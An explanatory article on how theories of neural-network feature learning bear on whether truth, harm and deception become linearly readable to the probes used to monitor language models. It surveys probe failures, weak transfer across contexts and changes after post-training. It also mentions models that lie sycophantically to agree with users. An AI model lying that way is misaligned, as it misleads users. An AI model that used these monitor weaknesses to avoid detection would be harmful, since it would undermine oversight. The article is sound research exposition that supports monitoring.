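# When safety-relevant concepts become linearly readable: what theories of feature learning predict

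## What does it mean for a concept to be linearly readable?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text by computing long lists of internal numbers. A concept such as truth, harm or deception is *linearly readable* in the model if a classifier can predict whether the concept is present just by multiplying those numbers by fixed weights and adding up the results. Many methods for monitoring AI systems depend on linear readability. Theories of feature learning, a branch of the mathematics of neural networks, describe how the internal numbers come to carry information during training, so they are relevant to whether such monitoring can work and from what point in training.

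### Layers, activations and training

A model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Each of its layers takes in one vector (a list of numbers) per token and puts out another, called an *activation*. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) compared models whose activations each hold between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. Researchers usually take the activation from the residual stream, the running sum of earlier layers' outputs that the model passes from one layer to the next.

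After the last layer the model compares the activation with a stored vector for each word it could produce. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write λ(x) for the final activation on a text x and γ(y) for the stored vector of a word y. The probability of y is then

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)),

where λ(x)ᵀγ(y) is the dot product: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add. A larger dot product means a likelier word.

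A model's *weights* are the numbers that determine what each layer does, and training sets them. The *loss* measures how badly the model predicts, and it is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. *Gradient descent* calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*.

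*Pretraining* is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. The resulting *base model* is then shaped into an assistant by *post-training*, for instance with example conversations and human feedback. The pretraining loss has no term for truth or harm, so if a direction for truth forms during pretraining, it is a by-product of learning to predict text.

### How to find a concept direction

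An activation with 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Suppose a researcher runs a few hundred true and false statements through a model and records the activation at one layer for each. The result is two clouds of points. A *concept direction* is a direction in this space along which activations shift when the concept is present, and the simplest estimate of it is the difference of class means,

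θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones.

The other common method is to train a *linear probe* on the activations while the model stays frozen. The probe gives each activation x the score w·x + b, and training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until true statements tend to score high and false ones low. Only the part of x along w affects the score, so, as Tsatsos notes, moving an activation any distance at right angles to w leaves its score unchanged.

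A difference of means and a trained probe can give different directions for the same concept. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a case in which a second feature, unrelated to truth, varies along a direction that is not perpendicular to the truth direction. A probe trained by logistic regression, the standard method, then tilts its weights to cancel the interference. This helps the probe classify statements but makes its weights a worse estimate of the truth direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that a difference of means is a displacement between activations, while a probe's weights are a rule for measuring activations, and that the two behave differently when the units change. If one coordinate of every activation is multiplied by ten, that coordinate of the displacement also grows tenfold, but the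 matching probe weight has to shrink tenfold to give the same score.

Classifying activations by their distance to the two class means often works about as well as training a probe. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model's activations predict whether its answer is correct. They first used labels to choose a subspace of two to eight dimensions. Classifying by distance to the class means in that subspace then came within 0.02 AUC of a trained probe. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

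Probes appeal to people who monitor models mainly because they add little computation, since the model already has to compute its activations. Google DeepMind has deployed probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their best probes, which were somewhat more elaborate than a linear classifier, performed about as well as a separate language model judging the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also report that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones. A monitor needs a direction that separates the inputs it meets in use as well as the examples in its training set.

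### Four claims that are easy to run together

A researcher who reports that a model "linearly represents" truth may mean any of several things, each of which needs its own evidence. The researcher may mean that a probe can decode truth on data like its training data, or that the probe's direction also works in new contexts. The researcher may also mean that the direction is prominent, accounting for a large share of the variation among activations, or that the model uses the direction to produce its output.

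Decoding is the easiest to establish. Cho and colleagues found AUCs of 0.80 to 0.97 for correctness across eleven models, on questions the probe had not seen. But a good score may reflect something correlated with the label, such as wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked this on Marks and Tegmark's statements, using a classifier that sees only the text. It was close to chance on most datasets. In one test of transfer to negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, it scored 0.50 where the published probes had reached accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99, so those probes were picking up more than wording.

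The evidence is less clear for harm. Tsatsos used a prompt set in which the safe questions deliberately contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"), and the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier given only the wording. On a second prompt set the margin fell to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so part of what they decode is the appearance of harm. Deception probes have a similar problem. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in research on misaligned behaviour, reports frequent false alarms on sarcasm and on lines that a model merely recites.

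The claim about new contexts is much stronger, and it fails in ways that are hard to foresee. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, among them empirical, logical and fictional, in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Each probe exceeded 0.95 AUC on its own kind and worked well on the other four. On sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user, the same probes fell to about 0.55. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so the model does have a general truth direction, but training on narrower data had not recovered it.

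Even a small change in context can change a concept's direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that adding an instruction to judge correctness made the truth directions for factual recall almost perpendicular to those found without it.

A concept is prominent when activations vary a lot with it compared with everything else that varies. Prominence is usually measured with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separated along the top two such directions in the larger Llama 2 models. But they designed their datasets so that little besides truth varied, and there is no reason to expect truth to rank so high on ordinary text, where topic and style vary too. A concept can also be easy to decode with labels but hard to find without them. In experiments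 by Cho and colleagues, features computed without labels reached only 0.51 to 0.62 AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

Only an intervention can show whether the model uses a direction, because that is a causal question. Marks and Tegmark added a truth direction to the activations of false statements and checked whether the model then labelled them as true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled the false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, they took directions from statements about cities and tested them on statements about Spanish words. The logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77, although the two were about equally accurate as classifiers.

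Marks and Tegmark also tried a direction that came from likely and unlikely text and had nothing to do with truth. It did worse than chance as a truth classifier on some datasets, yet it scored 0.70 on the intervention. They could not fully explain this, but they note that being true and being probable nearly coincide on the Spanish statements.

A direction can also decode a concept well without steering the model as expected. Ying and colleagues found that their general truth direction decoded well everywhere they tested it, but steering along it slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along most of the narrower directions strengthened it. The effects were small and the test covered only factual questions, so this doesn't prove that the model ignores the general direction, but it is a good reason not to infer use from decoding. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous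 and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports the same kind of mismatch between detecting deception and controlling it.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea behind all this work is called the *linear representation hypothesis*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) gives its best-known modern statement, that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes two versions of this claim. The strong version, that *all* features a network uses are directions, is false as a general claim, since language models place the days of the week on a circle. The weak version is that *some* features are directions, which is almost impossible to refute because any counterexample can count as one of the features that aren't. Neither version specifies which of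 the four claims is meant.

Park and colleagues gave three more exact versions, built on pairs of words that differ in a single concept, such as "king" and "queen".

- The *subspace* version requires the difference between the two vectors to point the same way for every such pair. This is the claim about new contexts in its most demanding form.
- The *measurement* version requires a linear probe to give the probability of the concept, which is the decoding claim.
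- The *intervention* version requires that adding a fixed vector changes the concept and leaves unrelated concepts alone. This is a claim about use.

None of the three is about prominence.

They then proved links between the versions. The first follows from the formula for P(y | x), which gives the log odds of "queen" against "king" as λ(x)ᵀ(γ(queen) − γ(king)). If the difference between the γ vectors is a positive multiple of one vector for all such pairs, that vector serves as a probe for all of them. A second theorem concerns intervention. If a concept has a single direction among the final activations (in a sense they define with pairs of sentences), adding that direction raises the concept's probability without changing the probabilities of unrelated concepts.

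The proofs assume that such directions exist. Park and colleagues showed by measurement that they do for concepts like gender and language in a Llama 2 model. The proofs also hold only for the last layer, but Lee and colleagues stress that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and that nobody has a full explanation for this.

They propose testing specific claims instead of asking whether the hypothesis is true in general. A testable claim specifies a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset, and separates *formation* (some linear map predicts the feature with an error below a stated limit) from *use* (changing the representation changes the output accordingly). Formation is the decoding claim, and it covers new contexts only if the dataset includes them.

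### The abstraction score

The claim about new contexts comes in degrees, and Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, use a number for it that neuroscientists had used before them. Take a concept that occurs in two contexts. Compute the difference of class means in each, u₁ and u₂. The *abstraction score* is the cosine of the angle between them:

α = (u₁ · u₂) / (‖u₁‖ ‖u₂‖).

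It is 1 when the two directions are parallel, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

An invented example shows what the score means for a probe. Each statement is true or false and is about either cities or medicine, and each activation has two coordinates. The class means for medicine can be arranged in two ways, while those for cities stay fixed.

| Statements | Mean if false | Mean if true | True minus false |
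|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | (1, 2) | (3, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Medicine, parallel case | (1, 4) | (3, 4) | (2, 0) |
| Medicine, perpendicular case | (2, 1) | (2, 3) | (0, 2) |

In the parallel case α = (2·2 + 0·0)/(2·2) = 1. In the perpendicular case α = (2·0 + 0·2)/(2·2) = 0.

Suppose we train a probe on cities alone, and each class forms a round, bell-shaped cloud with a standard deviation of 0.5. The probe learns to classify a statement as true if its first coordinate exceeds 2, and it errs on about 2.3% of city statements. In the parallel case, its error rate on medicine is the same, even though the change of topic shifts every activation upward. In the perpendicular case, true and false medical statements both centre on 2 in the first coordinate, so the probe does no better than chance, with a 50% error rate and an AUC of 0.5.

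Yet truth about medicine is no harder to decode than before. A new probe that uses the second coordinate brings the error rate back to 2.3%. A probe trained on both topics can add the two coordinates and use a threshold of 4, which gives about 8% errors on each topic. This is worse than a single-topic probe does on its own topic, but far better than guessing. Ying and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale, with a shared direction that narrow training misses.

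Yang and colleagues derive the general rule. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, and the probe's cut-off sits midway between the new context's class means, the error in the new context is about

Φ(−‖u₂‖α / 2σ),

where σ is the spread of the scores and Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. The error falls as α rises, but α is only part of it. With a spread of 5 instead of 0.5, the parallel case would give 42% errors despite a perfect score. The sign matters too. At α = −1 the cities probe would be wrong on medicine about 98% of the time. Marks and Tegmark saw this arrangement in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, where "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions; in the 70-billion-parameter model they shared one.

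Yang and colleagues also prove that α = 1 is equivalent to Park and colleagues' condition of a single shared direction, applied to class means.

Nearly perpendicular probe directions occur in real models. Cho and colleagues trained one probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and another on HaluEval, a test of made-up answers with a different format. The absolute cosine between the two directions was only 0.08. On HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probe scored 0.18 to 0.47, while the probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. Exactly perpendicular directions would have given 0.5, but in the formula a slightly negative α is enough to push the error above one half if the gap between the classes is wide compared with the spread.

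Moderate angles do much less damage. Tsatsos moved harm probes from base models to models that developers had trained further from them, so that the "context" was a new model instead of a new topic. The harm direction had rotated by 17° to 35°, which corresponds to cosines of 0.96 down to 0.82, and on the first prompt set the AUC changed by no more than 0.03. (In the invented example, α = 0.82 would raise the error from 2.3% to about 5%.)

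The angle between two probes also depends on how one measures it. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine between two probes' weights explained 56% of the variation in how well the probes transferred, while a version that gives less weight to coordinates in which the activations barely vary explained 98%.

All these measurements describe a model at one point in training, and further training can change their results separately. In the base versions of two Llama models, Ying and colleagues found that probes for other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUC of 0.74. After post-training, the AUCs fell to 0.62 and 0.59, although a probe trained directly on sycophantic lying still worked in the larger model. In that model, sycophantic lying was still decodable, but probes for other kinds of truth generalized to it less well. Yang and colleagues prove that the abstraction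 score can also rise and then fall within a single training run, and comparing probes across checkpoints has its own difficulties. A theory of feature learning therefore has to predict, for a given concept, layer and dataset, when in training a probe can decode the concept, when one direction works across contexts, when that direction becomes prominent, and when the model uses it.

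## When does training change a network's internal features at all?

A concept direction can form during training only if training changes the network's hidden activations (those between input and output). A very wide network can fit its training data while these activations stay almost exactly as they were when the weights were random. Researchers call this the *kernel regime*, or *lazy* training. Such a network can also learn in the *rich* regime, where the hidden activations change substantially. The two regimes lead to very different predictions about probes.

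### The kernel regime

Training starts from random weights w₀, the *initialisation*. Take a network with a single output f(x; w) for an input x. While the weights w are still close to w₀, calculus gives the approximation

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀),

where the gradient ∇f(x; w₀) lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The right-hand side is the *linearised* model. It can be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in the weights, so mathematicians can analyse its training precisely. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, point out that every network stays close to its linearised version at the beginning of training. They call training lazy if the two stay close until it stops.

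Suppose gradient descent reduces the squared error on training examples x₁, x₂, … with targets y₁, y₂, …. Each example moves the weights along its own gradient, in proportion to its error. The effect of that move on the output for some other input is the dot product of two gradients:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

This is the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced. A kernel is a measure of similarity between two inputs. With very small steps, and leaving out a constant for the learning rate (the size of the steps), the output changes at the rate

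df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

So an error on xᵢ changes the output on x a lot if Θ(x, xᵢ) is large, and not at all if it is zero.

This equation holds for any network, lazy or not. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it takes three lines to derive but looks hopeless to work with. The kernel is a sum over every weight, of which the largest models have trillions, and it changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that both problems disappear as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, if the weights are scaled in a particular way. The NTK then converges to a fixed function that does not depend on the random initial weights and stays constant throughout training. The network learns exactly as a classical kernel method does, using a measure of similarity that could have been written down before training. The drawback, according to the lectures,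 is that nothing that happens inside the network during training affects the result.

### Why each hidden activation barely moves

A network with one hidden layer of n units is enough to see how this can happen:

f(x) = s Σᵢ vᵢ hᵢ(x),  hᵢ(x) = φ(wᵢ · x).

Here wᵢ holds the incoming weights of unit i, and vᵢ is its outgoing weight. The function φ is nonlinear, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The factor s is the *output scale*. The initial weights are random numbers of size about 1. A sum of n such terms with random signs has size about √n, so Jacot and colleagues' scaling, s = 1/√n, gives an initial output of size about 1 at any width.

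Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, follow a single step of gradient descent through this network.

1. The weights wᵢ affect the output only through svᵢ, so their gradient has size about s, which is 1/√n.
2. With a learning rate of 1, the step therefore moves wᵢ, and with it the activation hᵢ, by about 1/√n.
3. That changes the output by s · vᵢ · Δhᵢ, or about 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n.
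4. The n contributions do not cancel. Δhᵢ is itself proportional to vᵢ, so every contribution contains vᵢ², which is never negative. Together they change the output by about 1.

Jacot and colleagues note in their proof that the change in each activation shrinks as the layer widens, but the collective change remains significant. The output therefore changes by a useful amount although no single activation moves noticeably.

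For a probe, the important quantity is the similarity between the activations of two inputs, which Yang and Hu call the *feature kernel*:

F(x, x′) = h(x) · h(x′) / n.

The NTK compares gradients, while the feature kernel compares activations. If every coordinate of h moves by about 1/√n, then F changes by at most about 1/√n, and this change vanishes as n → ∞.

### The mean-field limit

In *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) studied the same kind of network with s = 1/n. The smaller output scale shrinks the gradients, so the learning rate has to be n times larger. Working through the four steps above with these values for a layer of 10,000 units shows how the sizes change.

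| Approximate size after one step | s = 1/√n | s = 1/n, learning rate n times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Change in one hidden activation | 0.01 | 1 |
| Its effect on the output | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Total change in the output | 1 | 1 |

The output changes by the same amount in both cases, but in the second, each activation changes by about its own size, regardless of the layer's width.

Mei and colleagues treat each hidden unit as a particle whose position is its list of weights. The loss then has one term for each unit, which is lower the better the unit's response matches the target, and one for each pair of units, which is higher the more their responses overlap. Since the units are interchangeable, only the distribution of their positions matters. With very many units this cloud of particles becomes a smooth probability distribution ρ, and training moves it according to a differential equation,

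∂ρ/∂t = ∇ · (ρ ∇Ψ),

up to a factor for the step size. Ψ is a kind of landscape in which the particles roll downhill, and its shape depends on where all the others currently are.

The proof covers networks with one hidden layer that are trained on each example only once. Mei and colleagues tested it on an 800-unit network trained to tell apart two clouds of points in 40 dimensions, with the same centre but different spreads. No linear classifier on the inputs can do this well, because the clouds differ in how far their points lie from the centre. The distribution of the trained weights closely matched the equation's prediction.

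### What selects the regime

When the readout multiplies the hidden activations by a large factor, tiny changes in them are enough to fit the data, whereas a small factor requires large changes. Most of what theorists know about when training substantially changes a network's features follows from this.

Chizat and colleagues showed that a network need not be wide to train lazily. Almost any model becomes lazy if its initial output is zero and its output is multiplied by a large enough constant, because the weights then move by an amount inversely proportional to that constant. Larger initial weights have a similar effect, since doubling every initial weight in a ReLU network with q layers and no offsets multiplies the output by 2^q. In networks with one hidden layer, training becomes lazy whenever n · s grows without limit as the network widens. This happens when s = 1/√n, because the product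 is then √n. When s = 1/n, the product is always 1, which is the borderline case and gives the mean-field limit.

The learning rate comes in through an exact solution by Xu and Ziyin (2024), in *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network*. Their network has one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, and its inputs all lie on one line, which is a severe restriction, but the solution holds at any width. If both layers have learning rate η and initial variance σ², and the input and target have size 1, their formula for the speed of learning reduces to

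speed² = η²s² (1 + s²n²σ⁴).

The 1 in the bracket is the contribution of feature learning, and the other term is that of the kernel regime. With σ = 1, the second term equals n when s = 1/√n, so it dominates in wide networks. When s = 1/n it equals 1, and the two contribute equally. The shared learning rate η cancels out of this comparison, but it still affects how fast the network trains. At s = 1/n the speed is proportional to η/n, so a very wide network would hardly train without a larger learning rate. Xu and Ziyin also find that a mismatch between the layers' learning rates and their initial variances can push even a narrow network into the kernel regime.

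Two papers from 2026 describe the choice in similar terms. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) attributes it to initialisation scale, learning rate and width together, and *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a continuum between lazy and rich training that depends on how large the initial weights are, both overall and in one layer compared with another.

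Yang and Hu prove that in the infinite-width limit, a network either trains in a kernel regime or changes its last hidden layer's features, but not both. The result covers every recipe that sets each layer's multiplier, initial weights and learning rate as powers of the width, provided training neither blows up nor leaves the output unchanged. The proof is for fully connected networks with tanh or a smoothed ReLU as the nonlinearity, and for a number of training steps that does not grow with the width. The last condition may matter, since they cite a toy model in which a large learning rate takes a network out of the kernel regime after a time that grows with the logarithm of the width.

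In this classification, training with the usual default settings blows up unless the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, in which case the limit is a kernel regime. Yang and Hu therefore proposed *maximal-update parametrisation*, or µP, which sets the initial weights and learning rates so that every layer changes as much as it can without blowing up. With one hidden layer, µP gives the mean-field limit, and it extends the idea to deep networks. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) proves that µP is the only stable recipe of this kind that meets the paper's condition for feature learning. The result covers transformers (the architecture of today's language models) and Adam, a common variant of gradient descent.

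µP is useful in practice because the best learning rate for a small model stays about right for a wider one, though not for a deeper one. In a transformer, each block of layers adds its output to the residual stream. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of scaling down these outputs as the number of layers L grows. If the outputs are multiplied by 1/√L, activations still change during training, but the change due to each block gets ever closer to what its linearised version would produce. This kind of laziness is a weaker condition than a frozen feature kernel, because the activations can still change. Only multiplying by 1/L avoids this laziness. In language models of up to 1.9 billion parameters, the 1/L rule reached the same loss as µP with 11.8% less computation at the best combination of width and depth, and 34.4% less in a model with 179 layers.

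Experiments on images suggest that lazy training usually hurts performance. When Xu and Ziyin trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled pictures, taking one common initialisation out of the kernel regime raised test accuracy by about 5 percentage points, and moving another into it lowered it by about 10. Chizat and colleagues found that as image networks became lazy, they did no better than some classical linear methods. The same team also trained networks on targets produced by three hidden units. Lazy networks fitted the training data without finding the three units' directions, and they did worse on new data than non-lazy networks.

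### What each regime predicts for a probe

Training a linear probe in the usual way, with a penalty on large weights, produces weights that are a combination of the training activations, Σᵢ cᵢ h(xᵢ). The score for a new input is then

Σᵢ cᵢ h(xᵢ) · h(x),

and the coefficients cᵢ depend only on the labels and on dot products between training activations. So dot products determine everything the probe does. If training leaves them unchanged, a new probe on the trained network gives the same scores as one on the untrained network, and its AUC is the same. Yang and Hu draw this conclusion for transfer learning in general: in the kernel limit, pretraining has no effect on a linear classifier trained afterwards on the hidden features. They prove that it doesn't help even if one goes on to fine-tune the whole network.

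Training in the kernel limit also leaves other measurements fixed. A difference of class means is a combination of activations, so its dot product with any activation does not change. The cosine between two such differences, which is the abstraction score, and the shares of variance that principal component analysis finds are also fixed. Training in this limit therefore cannot make a concept easier to decode, more consistent across contexts or more prominent. It can only change how the network uses a direction, by changing the outgoing weights.

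Yang and Hu compared the kernel and feature-learning limits on Word2Vec, an early method for learning word vectors from text. They plotted the vectors for large US cities and for states. The vectors were essentially random in the kernel limit, but cities and states separated clearly in the feature-learning limit. A network with 64 hidden units separated them less clearly than the infinitely wide feature-learning network.

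*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that features can still evolve in the lazy regime if a ReLU network has at least two hidden layers, and supports this with an experiment on text. A finite-width experiment cannot refute the theorem that lazy networks learn no features in the infinite-width limit. But real networks also have finite width, and the theorem does not determine how much their features change.

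In the rich regime the similarities can change, which still leaves open what they change into. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, worked this out for the first step of gradient descent in a deep mean-field network without nonlinearities. Let K be the matrix of similarities between the N training inputs and y the list of their targets. After one step with learning rate η, the similarity matrix at layer ℓ is

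K + (η² d_ℓ / N²) K y yᵀ K, with d_ℓ = ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6.

The i-th entry of Ky is the sum of all examples' targets, each weighted by that example's similarity to example i. So the extra term makes two examples more alike if their neighbours have targets of the same sign, and less alike if the signs differ. The factor d_ℓ is 1 at the first layer, 5 at the second and 14 at the third, so deeper layers change more.

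This step makes the target more prominent but, as measured by AUC, no easier to read. Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) on the new features gives the same predictions as before, multiplied by a constant of at least 1. This leaves the order of the predictions unchanged, so the AUC stays the same. The step can make prediction errors smaller, but only if the inputs vary strongly along a direction related to the target. There is no reason to expect a concept unrelated to the training target to become more prominent. Over many steps, linear networks learn different patterns in the data at different times.

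### Readable without any learning

In the kernel regime, theory predicts that training does not change how linearly readable a concept is. The concept may still be readable, because a random hidden layer can make it linearly readable even if it is not so in the input.

The standard example is XOR, where two inputs are each 1 or −1 and the concept is present if exactly one of them is positive. No linear classifier on the two inputs can get all four cases right. With four ReLU units whose incoming weights are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), each case activates exactly one unit, with a value of 2. Adding the last two units and subtracting the first two then gives 2 when the concept is present and −2 when it is absent.

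Nobody has to choose these weights, because a wide layer with random weights contains units close to all four. In an infinitely wide random ReLU layer, the product of a unit's activations on two cases averages 1 if the cases are identical, 1/π ≈ 0.32 if they differ in one input, and 0 if they differ in both. Scoring each case along the difference of class means, and dividing by the number of units, gives 0.18 for both cases with the concept and −0.18 for both without it. A linear probe can therefore read XOR perfectly from this layer before the network has had any training.

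XOR is still less prominent than a simpler concept such as "the first input is positive". The squared distance between the class means is 0.36 for XOR and 1 for the simpler concept. XOR also has no direction shared by the two contexts, which are the two values of the second input. A probe trained only on cases where the second input is 1 ranks the other cases in exactly the wrong order, and the abstraction score between the two contexts is −0.47.

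Jacot and colleagues proved that, for inputs of equal length and any nonlinearity that is not a polynomial, the limiting NTK is flexible enough to fit any labels on a finite set of distinct inputs. They expect the last hidden layer of a random network to be similarly flexible, but they don't prove it. Either way, fitting known labels is much easier than predicting new ones. For example, whether a sentence that places a city in a country is true depends on geographic facts that are not in the sentence. A random network doesn't contain those facts either, so a probe on its activations should be close to chance on cities outside the probe's training set. Good probe scores on unfamiliar statements of this kind are therefore evidence that pretraining changed the features. But if a concept depends mostly on wording, as some measures of harm seem to, a probe on a random network could already do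 well. A high score on such a concept is little evidence that the features changed until someone has run the same probe on the untrained model for comparison.

### The last hidden layer is a special case

A network's output is a linear readout of its last hidden layer. So if the network has learned to predict its training target, its output weights are a linear probe for that target. This holds in both regimes.

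In the kernel regime this looks like a contradiction, since the similarities between activations have not changed. Yang and Hu's calculation shows how the two fit together. They split the change in output into

Δf = s v₀ · Δh + s Δv · h,

where v₀ holds the initial outgoing weights and h the activations after the step. In the second term the outgoing weights adapt to activations that have hardly changed, which any new probe could do as well. The first term comes from the small collective shift of the activations along v₀. With 10,000 units, this shift has a length of about 1, while the activation vector has a length of about 100. The outgoing weights pick the shift up because they already point along v₀. A new probe trained on a fixed number of examples has almost no chance of finding it, because the shift barely affects the dot products. So a direction can carry the target even though training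 a probe from scratch would not reveal it.

A language model is trained to predict the next token, and its output formula makes the log odds between any two tokens a linear function of the final activation. So if the model usually answers correctly when asked whether a statement is true, some direction in the final activation must separate "yes" from "no", whatever happened during training. This guarantee doesn't cover middle layers, which monitors often read, or cases where the model is writing about something else, which is usually when a monitor has to detect a lie or a harmful request.

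### Which regime do language models resemble?

The most direct evidence on pretraining comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*. They trained GPT-style models on web text with six optimisers (variants of gradient descent) and tracked how far the weights and hidden activations moved from their initial values. In a model with 124 million parameters, both had moved far after 5,000 steps with every optimiser, which is inconsistent with lazy training.

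However, this comparison cannot rule out that training merely rotated all activations together. Such a rotation would also lower the cosine between an activation and its initial value, but it would preserve every dot product, so a new probe would perform as well as one trained before the rotation. Yang and Hu prove that features that move substantially in their infinitely wide networks always change the feature kernel, which rules out a pure rotation there. Their proof does not cover transformers of ordinary width, so applying it to them is an analogy. Successful truth probes on unfamiliar statements are partial evidence that training did more than rotate the activations, since rotation alone could not have produced them.

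Language models do not match the mean-field limit exactly either. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of the model with widths from 192 to 768 and plotted the loss against the learning rate. The curve at width 192 had a different shape from the others, which suggests that the approximation no longer holds at that width.

The main finding of that work is that, after about 2,000 steps, models trained with different optimisers had nearly the same loss on each token, apart from a constant difference in overall loss. Meanwhile, their hidden activations grew less and less alike. Two models can therefore have closely matching losses but quite different activations, at least when the activations are compared coordinate by coordinate, so a loss curve is not enough to infer what a probe would find.

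Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights and usually moves them much less than pretraining does, so it is more likely to be lazy. Here, "lazy" means that the features learned in pretraining stay fixed. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that a language model's NTK grew during fine-tuning but kept almost the same direction, with a cosine above 0.99 between the initial and later kernels. It concludes that fine-tuning mainly amplifies existing directions.

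Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, are more cautious. They cite Malladi and colleagues, who proved that fine-tuning with a suitable prompt can follow the kernel equations under certain conditions, but found in experiments that it does not always do so. To make fine-tuning follow these equations, they penalize distance from the pretrained weights. The penalty keeps the weights within a fixed distance of their pretrained values however long training lasts. Without it, the bound on that distance grows in proportion to training time. Too strong a penalty can make the fine-tuned model worse at its task.

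A cosine of 0.99 also allows more change than one might expect. If fine-tuning added a perpendicular component a tenth as large as the original kernel, the cosine would still be 0.995. A concept such as truth probably accounts for much less than a tenth of the similarity between ordinary texts, so its direction could change completely without noticeably lowering the cosine.

Measurements of hidden activations suggest that post-training is not entirely lazy. Tsatsos measured a rotation of harm directions, but this is inconclusive because the activations might all have rotated together. Stronger evidence comes from Ying and colleagues, who found that probes for other kinds of truth detect sycophantic lying less well after post-training. How well a probe transfers from one set of inputs to another depends only on the dot products between activations, so if the inputs were the same before and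 after post-training, those dot products must have changed.

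## Which concepts does a network learn first?

In the rich regime, a network learns some patterns in its data long before others. For networks without nonlinearities, theorists can calculate the order exactly. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives it for a network with one hidden layer, and much of the later work on language builds on that solution.

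### Exact learning times in a linear network

The network turns an input x into hidden activations h = W₁x and then into an output W₂h. It can only compute linear functions, so after training a single matrix could replace both layers. But the two layers learn quite differently from a single one, because the gradient of each depends on the weights of the other.

Suppose training minimises the squared error, and the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally. Then everything that drives learning is in one matrix Σ, which records how strongly each input goes together with each target. The *singular value decomposition* splits this matrix into independent parts:

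Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part, called a *mode*, links a pattern of inputs v to a pattern of outputs u, and its strength s measures how closely the two go together.

The following small example of modes is adapted from *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018). The network receives the name of a living thing (canary, salmon, oak or rose) and has to predict its properties. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each has one property the others lack (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The strongest mode, with s = √7 ≈ 2.6, mainly captures what all four have in common. The next mode, with s = √3 ≈ 1.7, captures the difference between animals and plants. The differences between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have s = 1.

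Saxe and colleagues start from small weights, arranged so that each mode has its own path through the hidden layer. Let p be the weight from the mode's input pattern to the hidden layer, and q the weight from there to its output pattern. The network then reproduces the mode with size a = pq, while the correct size is s. With very small steps, and with τ standing for one divided by the learning rate, gradient descent gives

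τ dp/dt = q(s − pq),  τ dq/dt = p(s − pq).

Three steps turn this into an equation for a alone.

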